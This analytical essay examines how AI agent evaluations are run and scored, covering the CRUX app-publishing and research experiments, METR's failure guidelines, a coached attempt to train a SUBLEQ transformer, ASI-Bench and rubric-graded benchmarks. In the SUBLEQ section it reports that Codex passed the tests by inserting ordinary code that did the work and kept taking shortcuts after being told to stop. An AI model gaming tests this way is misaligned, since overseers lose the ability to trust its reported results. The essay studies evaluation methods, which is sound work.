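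The count also did not reflect faults in the app itself. Its sound switch does nothing, and one of its App Store screenshots has visible formatting errors. Apple's reviewers let both through. Publication is a clear success condition that is hard for the evaluator to skew, but it sets a low standard for quality. Someone had to inspect the app to judge its quality, as with the SWE-bench patches that passed the hidden tests.

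### Which obstacles are incidental?

Kapoor and colleagues want people to remove incidental obstacles, such as CAPTCHAs, so that the test shows the best an agent can do with enough money and support. Something possible today only under favourable conditions may soon be cheap and common. Apple needs time to change its review process, and it would have had no warning from a test that ended at the first login prompt. Such help is easy to give on a single long task but would be impractical on hundreds of benchmark tasks.

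Evaluators had considered repairing failures by hand before. In March 2024, METR (2024) published example guidelines for testing how capable a model might become with a moderate amount of further work. They sort failures by how easily someone could fix them:

- A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are a bug that cuts off the instructions and a refusal on ethical grounds. Evaluators should repair these during the test. They can fix the fault and start again, patch it and carry on from the same point, or simply count the run as a success.
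- A real failure has no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. Evaluators should try to reduce such failures on a separate set of practice tasks, but leave them alone in the test itself.
- A tradeoff has an easy fix that may do harm elsewhere. An agent may check its work so carefully that it runs out of budget, for example, but telling it to hurry could make it careless on other tasks. Evaluators can either repair tradeoffs during the test or work on them beforehand and then let any that remain count as failures.

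These guidelines would have produced much the same count as CRUX did. They class crashes and services that block automated visitors as bugs, which are always spurious failures. The lost credentials fit the guidelines' description of real failures, which include forgetting the goal and struggling to use earlier information. The invented phone number is less clear, because the guidelines list guessing at facts the model should look up as a tradeoff, so an evaluator could have classified it either way. The guidelines also class asking a person for clarification as a spurious failure, because nobody was there to answer in those tests. CRUX allowed the agent to ask for help, and inventing the number was partly a failure to do so.

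Agreement with METR's scheme is only modest support, because METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation in this way and described its recommendations as informed guesses. METR also noted in its accompanying guide that evaluators who treat too many failures as spurious will overestimate what a model can do.

The main objection to removing incidental obstacles is that the evaluator decides which ones are incidental. Apple, for example, blocks simulated clicks to stop software from approving sensitive actions. The block looks incidental if the test is whether an agent can prepare an app, but not if the test is whether agents could flood the App Store on their own. In the second case, a researcher who clicks the button removes one of the defences being tested. METR's guidelines class bot-blocking as an unintended difficulty of the task. That makes sense for a laboratory exercise in which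 a website happens to block the agent, but much less for a test of how well a real platform can keep agents out.

A spammer can click the button too, so an agent with a little human help is a realistic threat even if it could never publish an app alone. The experiment supports a warning about a person and an agent working together, but not a claim that agents can publish apps entirely by themselves. Kapoor and colleagues say that the agent did not fully automate the process.

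Their more general reply is that evaluators should say beforehand what they are measuring and how much help they will allow, and then document the help they give. This makes it harder to excuse a failure afterward. The experiment followed this advice in part. Before the run, the researchers separated avoidable from unavoidable help and told the agent that help with CAPTCHAs would not count against it. But they could not list every obstacle that might arise in a live system, so they had to classify the crash after it happened. A rule against counting crashes would have settled that case, but it would also have excused crashes that the agent caused.

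Readers who disagree with a decision about an unforeseen case can redo the count, but only if the records are complete. Someone with only the paper would not know about the login and would have trouble identifying the fourth uncounted intervention. The researchers have published the full logs, so others can check the details.

METR suggests in its guidelines that a third party make such checks, though to guard against scores that are too low rather than too high. A company testing its own model for dangerous abilities may prefer a low score, so METR wanted an outsider to read the transcripts and confirm that the evaluators were entitled to leave the remaining failures in the results. In an experiment like CRUX's, where removing obstacles makes the agent look more capable, the outsider would need to examine the failures that people repaired.

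## Research tasks with and without human guidance

In the iPhone experiment, people restarted software and approved logins, but nobody told the agent how to build an app. Two other experiments from 2026 varied the help agents got with the work itself. In one, a researcher coached two agents as they worked on a machine-learning problem. In the other, experts wrote several versions of each task's instructions in advance, with progressively less advice about method.

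### Training a transformer to act as a computer

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine-learning researcher who also belongs to the CRUX team, describes the coaching in *Can You Train a Computer?* (2026). He gave the same prompt to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. He wanted a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, that could run programs in SUBLEQ. This programming language has only one instruction, which takes three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and works in two steps:

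1. Subtract the number in memory cell *a* from the number in cell *b*, and store the result in cell *b*.
2. If the result is zero or less, jump to instruction *c*. Otherwise, go on to the next instruction.

Suppose cell *a* holds 3 and cell *b* holds 7. The first time the instruction runs, cell *b* drops to 4 and the program moves on. If the program returns to the same instruction, cell *b* drops to 1, and on the third visit it reaches −2 and the program jumps. With enough memory, chains of such steps can carry out any computation.

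The transformer receives the program, the memory and a counter that marks the current instruction, and it has to output their state one instruction later. A loop then feeds the output back in until the program ends. In 2023, Papailiopoulos and his colleagues built such a transformer by hand-picking its weights, the numbers that determine what a network does. He now wanted to know whether training, in which an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to fit examples, could find them. One of his students had tried this for a couple of weeks without success, and Papailiopoulos knew of nobody who had managed it. A month after his post, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) reported in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* that they had trained a small transformer to run programs in a different language that can also express any computation.

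The prompt allowed the agents to train the network, set its weights by hand or combine the two, but not to write SUBLEQ's rules as ordinary code inside the network. The tests covered single instructions, short programs, random programs and longer calculations such as square roots. The network had to get at least 99% right in each group.

### What the agents did alone

Kapoor and colleagues summarise Round 1 as a fully autonomous attempt in which both agents failed and cheated. In the original account, both agents failed to train a network, but Codex then added ordinary code that applied the jump rule and fetched the right numbers from memory before the transformer received them. This hybrid passed the tests, so automatic scoring alone would have counted it as a success. Papailiopoulos got a full list of the shortcuts by asking Codex where it had cheated.

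Claude Code switched to setting the weights by hand, as the prompt allowed. Its first version did the subtraction in ordinary code and used a non-standard form of attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to select relevant inputs. Papailiopoulos asked whether this was a real transformer. Claude Code replied that it wasn't and built a real one, which passed all the tests with four layers, compared with nine in the 2023 design.

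Under the written rules, Claude Code therefore succeeded in Round 1 after one challenge from a person. This looks like a failure only because Papailiopoulos wanted a trained network. In Round 2 he gave the agents more guidance but also narrowed the success condition, so the two rounds differ in more than the amount of help.

### What Papailiopoulos told them

He sent Codex about 26 messages in two sessions and Claude Code 22 messages in one long session. His post describes some of them:

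| When | Agent | What he said | How much of the solution it contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, after the first hand-built version | Claude Code | Asked whether it was a real transformer | None; he was enforcing the prompt |
| Round 2 | Codex | Told it to use the laptop's graphics chip, try a bigger model, train for longer and not give up | Very little |
| Round 2 | Codex | Told it to stop taking shortcuts | None; Codex continued to take them |
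| Round 2, after rule violations | Claude Code | Objected when it modified the attention mechanism and moved the program counter outside the network | None; he was enforcing the prompt |
| Round 2 | Claude Code | Asked it to match the scale of a historic computer | The size of the memory |
| Round 2, after it tried a vocabulary of about 65,000 symbols | Claude Code | Suggested splitting numbers into bytes | A central design decision |

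The suggestion to Claude Code about bytes probably helped more than all the messages to Codex combined, although Codex had slightly more help if we count interventions, as CRUX did. Claude Code had been using a separate symbol for every possible number, so the network had to choose among about 65,000 answers for each memory cell. A byte has only 256 possible values. Papailiopoulos thinks the switch to bytes was arguably the most important reason the training worked.

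The finished network has 32 memory cells, each holding a number from −128 to 127. It got all of about 3,700 new single steps right, and more than 99.5% of about 800 tests on programs it had never seen run in full. Its longest correct calculation took 61 steps and found the square root of 100.

Claude Code did all the engineering and contributed some useful ideas about the order of the training examples. It is hard to say who deserves credit for the rest. For example, Papailiopoulos reports the effect of one change to the training as a finding, without saying whose idea the change was. Only two of the network's 33 symbols change at each step, so a network that just copies its input is already about 94% correct. Giving the changing symbols 100 times as much weight in training forced the network to learn the calculation.

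Codex never trained a network that reached 99% on all the tests, although it produced 27 versions in about 36 hours. It had chosen a harder problem, with numbers up to about 8 million, and its remaining errors came mainly from writing large values, which Claude Code's network never had to handle. Papailiopoulos didn't steer it towards smaller numbers. He believes Codex would have succeeded with the kind of help he gave Claude Code, but he hasn't tested this. He says he would reject the comparison between the agents as confounded if he were reviewing it.

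He nevertheless concludes that direction mattered more than encouragement to try harder. This is plausible, but one guided effort per agent on problems of different difficulty can't establish it. *From Tasks to Turns* (2026) makes a better-controlled comparison, using artificial guidance in the style of either an expert or an ordinary user. On matched command-line tasks, the work scored 81.04% for quality with expert-style guidance and 70.65% with ordinary guidance. The expert-style guidance supplied new information about twice as often. On two other sets of tasks, scores were above 98% with both styles, so better guidance had little room to help.

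### Learning between rounds

Claude Code succeeded with guidance in Round 2 after failing in Round 1, and Papailiopoulos had learned from the failure. He had seen Claude Code replace the standard attention mechanism in Round 1, so he knew to watch for that in Round 2. He had also seen it use a separate symbol for every number in its hand-built design. A guided run that follows a failed one benefits both from having a helper and from what the helper has learned since, and comparing the two rounds can't separate these benefits.

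Additional runs could have separated the effects of live guidance, lessons from Round 1, and luck. A fresh agent could have received a written list of the lessons and then worked alone. If it succeeded, live guidance would have been unnecessary. An expert who knew nothing about Round 1 could have guided another fresh agent, to show how much live guidance helps without those lessons. Several more unguided attempts would have shown how often an agent succeeds by luck.

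Papailiopoulos considered giving both agents the same recipe but decided this would answer a less interesting question. That was reasonable because he mainly wanted to know whether anyone could train such a network at all, and the network works no matter who thought of using bytes. But the confound matters when people cite the experiment as evidence of what agents can do with or without help.

### ASI-Bench: withdrawing written guidance

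Giving every agent the same recipe would have made the input scripted instead of bespoke. *ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses scripted input on a large scale, with 60 research tasks in 11 fields from mathematics to robotics (the name refers to artificial superintelligence). Each task has four prompts, all with the same data, required outputs and scoring rules.

In one task, the agent receives snapshots of a changing two-dimensional pattern and has to predict how it will look later. Zhou and colleagues publish the prompts for this task at all four levels:

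| Level | What the prompt supplies | Advice in the pattern task | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | The method, equations and procedure | The equation behind the pattern, a numerical method and formulas for each time step | 50.91 |
| B2 | The general method, without the details | The type of equation and several suitable methods | 29.10 |
| B3 | Only the aim, data, constraints and required outputs | None | 26.62 |
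| B4 | The B3 prompt plus irrelevant information | Unrelated equations, stray guesses and chatter about sport and meetings | 26.99 |

The averages cover 18 configurations, which combine 12 models with various scaffolds and reasoning settings. Zhou and colleagues ran all but one configuration three times.

Removing the detailed procedure lowers the average score from 50.91 to 29.10, a drop of 21.81 points (the paper reports 21.82 because it uses unrounded scores). Removing the advice about method as well lowers the average by another 2.48 points, to 26.62. Zhou and colleagues conclude that agents have more trouble turning a method into a working procedure than choosing the method.

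### What the two drops reveal

All 18 configurations did worse without detailed instructions, by at least about 13 points, which is strong evidence that the instructions help. It is less clear which part of them made the difference. In the pattern task, B1 gives the exact equation, but B2 describes only its general features, so an agent at B2 has to work out the equation as well as write a program to solve it. It could lose points by choosing the wrong equation, even if it could have planned the calculation without trouble. A prompt with the equation but no procedure would help to show whether agents struggle with choosing the equation or planning the calculation.

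The small drop from B2 to B3 doesn't show that agents are good at choosing methods. Zhou and colleagues describe B2 as specifying the method, but its prompt for the pattern task lists several reasonable methods, so agents have some choice to make at both levels. Advice about method also helps little when an agent can't carry the method out.

The individual scores suggest that this may be part of the explanation. The five configurations that scored below 20 at B2 lost an average of only 0.7 points without the advice, while the eight that scored between 30 and 46 lost 4.2. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model at B3, rose from 49.57 to 51.60 at its highest reasoning setting. Perhaps it could already choose a method without advice, while the weakest agents couldn't use the advice they got, so removing it would lower neither's scores much. This pattern is only suggestive, because some configurations'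 scores had standard deviations of around five points between runs.

The advice at B2 also seems to have increased token use. Agents used an average of 4.35 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task at B1 and 6.91 million at B2, but only about 5.4 million at B3. Zhou and colleagues suggest that partial guidance commits an agent to an approach and leaves it to reconstruct the missing details. On average, agents given advice about method scored 2.48 points higher than agents given no advice and used about 27% more tokens.

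Irrelevant information made almost no difference to the average score, which differed by 0.37 points between B3 and B4. However, the "irrelevant" text in the pattern task includes a long list of possibilities, among them both techniques that the B1 procedure combines. Zhou and colleagues tell task contributors that a B4 prompt should not reveal the intended method, but this one contains a hint for an agent that can recognise it. A difference near zero could therefore come from distraction and useful hints cancelling each other out on some tasks.

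### Fitting the help to the difficulty

ASI-Bench gives every agent the same prompts, so researchers who learn from watching one agent fail can't add those lessons to another's prompt without changing the benchmark. This keeps the researchers' learning from confounding comparisons between levels. More than 40 experts spent over 31,000 hours on ASI-Bench, or about 500 hours for each task in the final set.

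Papailiopoulos needed fewer than 50 messages for his two agents, and he could respond to problems he hadn't foreseen. But the messages he sent to Claude Code would not have helped Codex in the same way. Codex was already converting numbers to bytes in Round 1, so the most valuable suggestion to Claude Code would have helped it little. Codex needed someone to suggest smaller numbers. To help two agents equally, an evaluator has to tell them different things and then judge whether the help was equal.

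Scripted guidance has the opposite weakness because it can't respond to the agent's mistakes. The B1 prompt for the pattern task explains how to calculate every time step, but nobody points out the mistake if the agent copies a formula wrongly. Even with full instructions, the best configuration, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, scored only 72.29. A person watching might have fixed some of the remaining errors with a sentence, or might have been unable to help. ASI-Bench can't show which, because it tests only how much agents depend on written methods. Zhou and colleagues claim more broadly that agents depend heavily on human guidance, but that includes live help, which they did not test.

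Like the advice at B2, the suggestion about bytes named an approach and left Claude Code to work out the details. It seems to have determined the outcome, while B2's advice raised scores by only 2.48 points on average. One likely reason is timing, since Papailiopoulos was responding to a fault he could see, while the ASI-Bench experts had to write their advice without knowing where a particular agent would go wrong. But the tasks were also very different, and Papailiopoulos singled out this message after seeing that the training had worked, so the contrast is only weak evidence that well-timed advice helps more.

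In *PersonaScienceBench*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to make scripted help more responsive. In their version of 40 ASI-Bench tasks, the agent gets the B3 prompt, and a language model playing a researcher gets advice from B2. The simulated researcher reviews the agent's plan before the work starts and the results afterwards, so it can respond to the agent's proposals while drawing on the same B2 advice each time. It may also offer general scientific knowledge beyond that advice, so the help still varies from run to run. The agent and the researcher use the same model, so a stronger agent may also get better help. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores describe the pair and can't isolate the agent's own ability.

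## Research papers graded by the authors of the original study

ASI-Bench fixes its experts' advice and its scoring rules in advance. CRUX's experiment on AI research instead gave agents no written method and had people judge the results. Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent the central question of an unpublished paper and six days to write a paper of its own. The unpublished paper's authors then graded the agent's work as if reviewing it for a conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the original authors without seeing their answer.

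### Writing the question, setting the budget and grading

Both unpublished papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. One came from a team that included David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The team asked whether researchers can split a language model's "persona", its stable pattern of behaviour, into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. The other paper, by Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and his coauthors, was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Its accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples it is given. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data change harmlessly.

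According to Kirgis and colleagues, the original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. But the TabPFN question comes close to giving a hint. It asks for a method that depends on the special features of models like TabPFN, lists four such features, and adds, "A detector that doesn't use these affordances is leaving signal on the table." The agent tried several signals from inside the model, and none beat methods that don't use the model's internals. In his review, Nguyen agreed from his own experience that these signals don't work. The original authors may have found a better use for the same features, but their paper was not yet public when the evaluation came out, so readers could not check.

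The authors also helped set the budget by estimating how much computing power the question would need. Each agent got a virtual Linux computer, web access, $3,000 of credits for Claude Opus 4.8 and further credits for renting graphics processors. It ran in OpenClaw, the scaffold from the iPhone experiment, and could check its remaining time and money at any point. It could also get reviews of its drafts from three outside AI tools and from a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form.

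At the end, the authors filled in a conference-style form for each paper:

| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

### Sound engineering, poor judgement

The agents handled all the engineering except for one bug in OpenClaw. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. This was better than the team had expected. Twelve collaborators had answered a survey before the runs, and nine of the 11 who answered a question about likely mishaps thought an agent would get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve. The collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance that the original authors would at least weakly accept a paper.

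The reviewers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The trouble started when those ideas did not work. The team spent over a hundred hours on the logs, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the essay that accompanies the paper, and identified five recurring failures:

- The agents misjudged what a good conference would accept. They relied on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings.
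- They responded uncreatively to criticism. When AI reviewers rejected a draft, the agents narrowed its claims and added caveats.
- They did not backtrack effectively. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction again, although it had about 110 hours left.
- They managed their resources badly. The two runs used only $1,130 and $1,235 of the $3,000, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.
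- They drifted away from their instructions. The personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five, and both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, for which NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

Page length can be counted, but some of the other failures are matters of interpretation. The coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, showed poor judgement or could not abandon an early belief. The design may also have contributed. Each agent had to produce a paper and could not just report that it had failed. Kirgis and colleagues think this may have led the TabPFN agent, whose detectors had not worked, to claim that no such detector could exist.

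To find out whether OpenClaw had caused the first paper's weaknesses, the team repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Whenever the agent stopped with time and money left, another GPT-5.6 Sol model reviewed the draft and told the agent to keep working. The new paper again reported a negative finding, made no novel contribution and relied on experiments that were too small. It improved on Claude's paper in one way, by using data with real-world shifts, whereas Claude's experiments had relied almost entirely on artificial ones.

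Claude left more than half its money unspent, while GPT-5.6 Sol used up its $3,000 in just over two days and had only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. Kirgis and colleagues call both poor resource management, though the mistakes are opposite. They concede that GPT-5.6 Sol's spending partly explains its small experiments, so their argument that a larger budget would not have helped is weaker for this run than for Claude's. They report no score from the original authors for the new paper, so the judgement that it failed in similar ways seems to be the team's own.

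### A repair, an extra day and a rewrite

Kirgis and colleagues list three interventions, but the list is incomplete. According to another passage, people also provided credentials and set up the repository, though this routine help did not concern the research.

The repair dealt with a conflict between OpenClaw and the cryptographic signatures that Anthropic attaches to its models' reasoning. The conflict crashed the session, so the team changed the scaffold to start a new session and point the agent back to its project files. This change had nothing to do with the quality of the agent's work. It let the agent continue, but each reset erased context the agent had built up, so a scaffold without the bug might have led to better papers.

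The TabPFN run needed 14 resets and the personas run needed five. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered, because they saw no difference in quality between the two papers. But the run with more resets got the lower score. The two runs also had different questions and graders, so we can't tell whether the resets were the reason. The Codex run is better evidence for their view, because it did not have this bug and still produced a weak paper.

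The team granted the 24-hour extension, by contrast, in response to what the agents had written. By the original deadline, both had submitted drafts with a report that rated their own work a "Weak Reject" and described what they would do with more time, and the team wanted to see the best they could do. The original limit was 120 hours, so the six days in the paper's description include the extension. The extra day could hardly have lowered the grades, and it doesn't seem to have raised them much. The personas agent spent nine hours of it testing a new method, which failed, and the TabPFN agent's reviewer rated the final draft a "Weak Reject" again.

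GPT-5.6 Sol apparently had all six days from the start, since it still had nearly 100 hours left after two days. The team had improvised this time allowance for Claude, then made it a fixed condition for the next model.

The request for a rewrite was the most tailored of the three. The team found the papers inscrutable and asked the agents to make them more accessible. If this had any effect on the clarity scores, it probably raised them, but they were still only 1/4 and 2/4. These scores are for writing the agents revised after a person complained, and their unprompted writing would presumably have scored no better.

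The team meant all three interventions to help, so they are unlikely to explain the two rejections. A more serious complaint comes from Cong Lu, who helped create an earlier research system called the AI Scientist. Lu thinks that the team gave its agents too few guard rails and that a more restrictive scaffold would easily have solved some of the problems, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news report in *Nature*. Asked in the survey whether a better scaffold could have prevented a failure, three respondents said yes, eight said maybe and one said no.

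One of the team's rules supports Lu's point. The scaffold barred agents from writing the paper during the first 48 hours to make them explore more ideas, but a subagent could waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient. A stricter scaffold would have enforced the 48 hours, although the agents might still have used the time badly. The team tried to improve the scaffold by giving Claude Fable 5 the logs of earlier pilot runs, but the model made sweeping changes based on single examples and did not fix the main problems.

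### Graders who had already worked on the question

Few people could judge these papers as knowledgeably as the original authors, who had spent months on the same questions. Their findings were unpublished, so the agents could not have copied them. Nguyen's review of the TabPFN paper shows how useful this knowledge can be. He recognised that the agent's proposed test was either one existing method or a fraction of another. He asked why the agent had written its own version of a competing detector when the original code was public. He agreed that the agent's signals didn't work, but called it "a huge leap" to conclude that no signal could.

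But the authors' months of work also gave them a preferred approach. In a side comment in his review, Africa says the personas paper "basically misses the point of our paper", though he adds that he wouldn't put this in a real review. The agent had never seen the original paper. Africa explains that part of the point was to create a space of traits for training future personas, which the agent's question did not mention. In the main review he also criticises the lack of a practical use, so his own aims may have influenced the grade. The reviewers also knew that an AI agent had written the papers, which could have made them harsher, or perhaps more patient with strange prose.

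The graders were also involved in the evaluation in other ways. Africa, Voudouris and Nguyen coauthored the paper that reports it, and Stephan Rabanser, who coauthored the original TabPFN study, was on the core team that ran the experiment. Africa and Voudouris also answered the survey, so they had estimated the chance of a good grade before they helped decide one. Kirgis and colleagues quote a progress report in which Africa describes how the agent's hypotheses narrowed, so he may have followed the personas run as well, whereas a conference reviewer would normally see only the finished paper.

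Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that non-blind grading is not ideal, but reply that the papers were unambiguously poor. The agents' AI reviews support this to some extent. The reviewing subagent had no competing method to defend, yet it made many of the same criticisms. For example, it called the personas agent's traits "hand-picked", as Africa did. But it was less severe than the human experts, and it never accepted a draft, so nobody knows whether it would have recognised a good one. One of the outside tools recommended accepting early drafts. The human reviewers also praised some things, including the frank discussion of limitations in the TabPFN paper, which makes it less likely that they were simply hostile to AI-written work.

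The team also invites other experts to judge the results, but they can do this only for the personas paper. The team withheld the agent's TabPFN paper, which received the lower of the two scores, along with its detailed logs while the original study was unpublished.

Bias could also have entered before the grading. Some members of the core team are known for arguing that AI systems are unlikely to start improving themselves uncontrollably soon. They chose the papers, designed the scaffold and interpreted the logs, and they admit that they may have noticed failures more readily when these fitted their expectations. To counter this, they gave the agents generous budgets, did several dry runs, collected forecasts beforehand and published their disagreements. The accompanying essay says they would like "adversarial collaborators" on the core team for future evaluations. Someone who expects agents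 to succeed might well design a better scaffold or read the logs differently, but the graders, who wrote the original study, would still have their own approach to the question.

### Blind peer review and the NeurIPS experiments

An alternative is blind peer review, in which reviewers don't know who wrote a paper. In 2025, Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist to a workshop, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues object that a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

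They also object that acceptance depends heavily on which reviewers a paper gets, and cite the NeurIPS experiments with two committees. *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (2024) gives the 2014 decisions on 166 papers:

| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, calculate that two committees choosing at random would have agreed on about 64% of decisions at the conference's usual acceptance rate. The real committees agreed on 74%, only slightly better than chance.

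By 2021, submissions had grown more than fivefold, and NeurIPS (2021) repeated the experiment with a random 10% of them. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees disagreed on 23% of papers, much the same result as before. The acceptance rate was 22.7% for papers in the experiment and 25.8% for the rest. NeurIPS suggests that authors may have behaved differently because of the experiment, which could have skewed the results a little.

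Rejections were more consistent than acceptances. In 2014, Committee 2 also rejected 101 of the 123 papers that Committee 1 rejected, or 82%. Much of this agreement arose because Committee 2 rejected 73% of all papers. Still, a second set of reviewers would probably have rejected the agents' papers too, especially given their low scores. A second opinion would have been much more important if the original authors had accepted one of the papers.

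The NeurIPS experiments are good evidence against relying on a single acceptance, but they don't show that original authors would be more consistent graders. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, a related NeurIPS study, found that authors vastly overestimated their papers' chances of acceptance and that coauthors disagreed about the quality of their joint work. Graders who overrate their own paper may expect too much of an agent that attempts the same question. Another author of the personas study might also have given a different score, but Kirgis and colleagues publish only one completed form for each paper, so readers can't tell.

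Graders can know that an AI system wrote a paper without having a competing answer of their own. In *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe four attempts to have AI agents autonomously produce research papers. Three failed, and the fourth led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors. Its reviewers therefore knew that an AI system had written the paper, but they had not necessarily worked on the same question. Reporting the failed attempts lets readers see the success rate, but acceptance at a new conference for AI-written papers is hard to compare with acceptance at NeurIPS.

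### What another shadow evaluation would repeat

Kirgis and colleagues call shadow evaluations repeatable, because any unpublished paper with willing authors can provide a new test, and the design also works with newer models. That is true of the procedure. But a new paper comes with a new question and new graders, so the measurement is not the same. As a rough model, we can write an agent's score as

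score = agent's ability + ease of the question + leniency of the graders + chance

If a newer model scored 4/6 on a third paper, it might be a better researcher than Claude Opus 4.8, or it might have had an easier question or more generous graders. The existing scores of 2/6 and 1/6 are hard to compare for the same reason.

Testing newer models on the old questions would help, but only while the original studies are unpublished. The team could reuse the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol because that study had not yet come out. The personas study is already public, so an agent with web access could look up the findings, and a later model might have seen them in training. A better plan would be to run several agents on each new question before publication and have the same authors grade all the papers without knowing which agent wrote which. The scores would then be fairly comparable, even if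 the graders were strict.

Newer results from other tests can't replace the missing ones. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own work and found that none met its standard for an employee. This suggests that later models still have trouble with some professional work, but the test used different tasks and a different standard.

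Repeating the grading is much easier than repeating the research, because other people can read the same paper. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) is a benchmark in which an AI reviewer grades physics research against a rubric written in advance. Its researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade saved work. Claude made the same pass-or-fail decision as the original reviewer on almost all of GPT-6 Astra's attempts, but graded models from its own family more leniently. Independent experts could regrade the agent's personas paper in the same way, and any consistent difference from Africa's scores would help to show how much his position mattered.

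The shadow evaluations also lack a human comparison like the human-written patches in METR's maintainer study. Africa and Nguyen did not grade a paper by a human researcher who had spent six days on the same question with the same budget, and their own studies took months. The grades are good evidence that the agents' papers fell well short of a leading conference's standard, but a human researcher working under the same conditions might have fallen short too.

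## Experts' standards written into rubrics before the test

The researchers who graded the shadow evaluations identified flaws in the agents' papers as they read them. For *Into the Unknown*, ten scientists, nearly all of whom have worked with US Department of Energy national laboratories, set the standards before any agent had written a paper. For each of 15 papers, one of its authors proposed a follow-up that, as far as they knew, nobody had published. They also stated the conditions the follow-up would have to meet, and no scientist was needed for grading after that.

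Each agent gets the original paper with its code and data, plus a task specification that sets out the direction, the success conditions, the files to hand in and what must stay the same as in the original study. Lee and colleagues say the specification contains every condition in the rubrics, so an agent should not fail because of a hidden requirement, as can happen in SWE-bench. Agents have web access and no time limit.

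### From a research direction to a grade

One task starts from a 2018 paper on SNAP, a method for predicting the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them. SNAP uses a hand-designed formula to turn the positions of an atom's neighbours into a list of numbers, called a descriptor. It then combines these numbers with fitted coefficients to get the energy. The scientist's direction was to replace the hand-designed descriptor with one learned from data, and to test how accurate it is, how much training data it needs and whether it works for other metals.

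Claude Opus 5 turned this into a draft specification and rubrics, which the scientist edited line by line. In the draft, the strongest result for data efficiency was to match SNAP's full-data accuracy with at most half the training data, on the one group of atomic configurations plotted in the original paper. The scientist replaced that group with several more complex groups, including liquids and surfaces. The scientist also dropped a speed target and, in one rubric item, replaced the name of a software setting with its physical meaning, that an isolated atom has zero energy.

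Edits to other tasks show why the drafts needed an expert. One item in a plasma physics rubric was whether the paper reported all of its seeds, and the scientist specified that this meant random number seeds, not seed lasers. Another draft treated two methods as part of a software package, when the agent would have to write them. The same draft required improvement on the "vast majority" of five test functions, which the expert changed to at least four.

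On the SNAP task, GPT-5.6 Sol's method beat SNAP in one comparison but did worse when fitted to all the data. It also missed the data-efficiency target and did worse on the other three metals. The agent reported these shortfalls candidly instead of trying another approach, but the paper still did not meet the scientist's conditions.

Another submission on this task, apparently Claude Fable 5's, shows the limits of the rubric. Two items score whether published work motivates the new descriptor and how seriously the paper engages with that work. The automated judge rated both highly because the paper compares its method with SNAP and several rivals. The scientist agreed that it made these comparisons, but objected that they summarised earlier work without explaining why the new method took the form it did.

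The judge may also have been too harsh on Claude Fable 5's submission. According to the verdict, configurations were missing from the tests on other metals, but a later audit of the run found records that contradict this. Lee and colleagues left the verdict unchanged.

### Three conditions and two pass rules

The rubrics break the scientists' standards into small questions, or items. Each item belongs to one of three conditions:

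1. Integrity: the work contains no fabrication and no claims that a reader can't verify.
2. Completeness: the agent has handed in everything needed to grade the work.
3. Sufficiency: the work meets the scientist's success conditions.

For condition *k*, the judge's answers give the share of items passed:

*p*ₖ = items passed / all items for condition *k*

Under the strict rule, a submission meets the condition (*G*ₖ = 1) only if *p*ₖ = 1. Otherwise *G*ₖ = 0. A looser rule requires only *p*ₖ ≥ 0.9. A submission is valid if it meets all three conditions under the strict rule:

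*V* = *G*₁ × *G*₂ × *G*₃

The benchmark's main score is the share of submissions with *V* = 1. It was zero for all nine agents. This table gives the number of submissions that met each condition, first under the strict rule and then under the 90% rule:

| Agent | Integrity | Completeness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (15 submissions) | 11 / 13 | 1 / 8 | 0 / 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (15) | 6 / 9 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 3 |
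| Claude Opus 5.5 (15) | 4 / 9 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 3 |
| Six other agents (90) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 |

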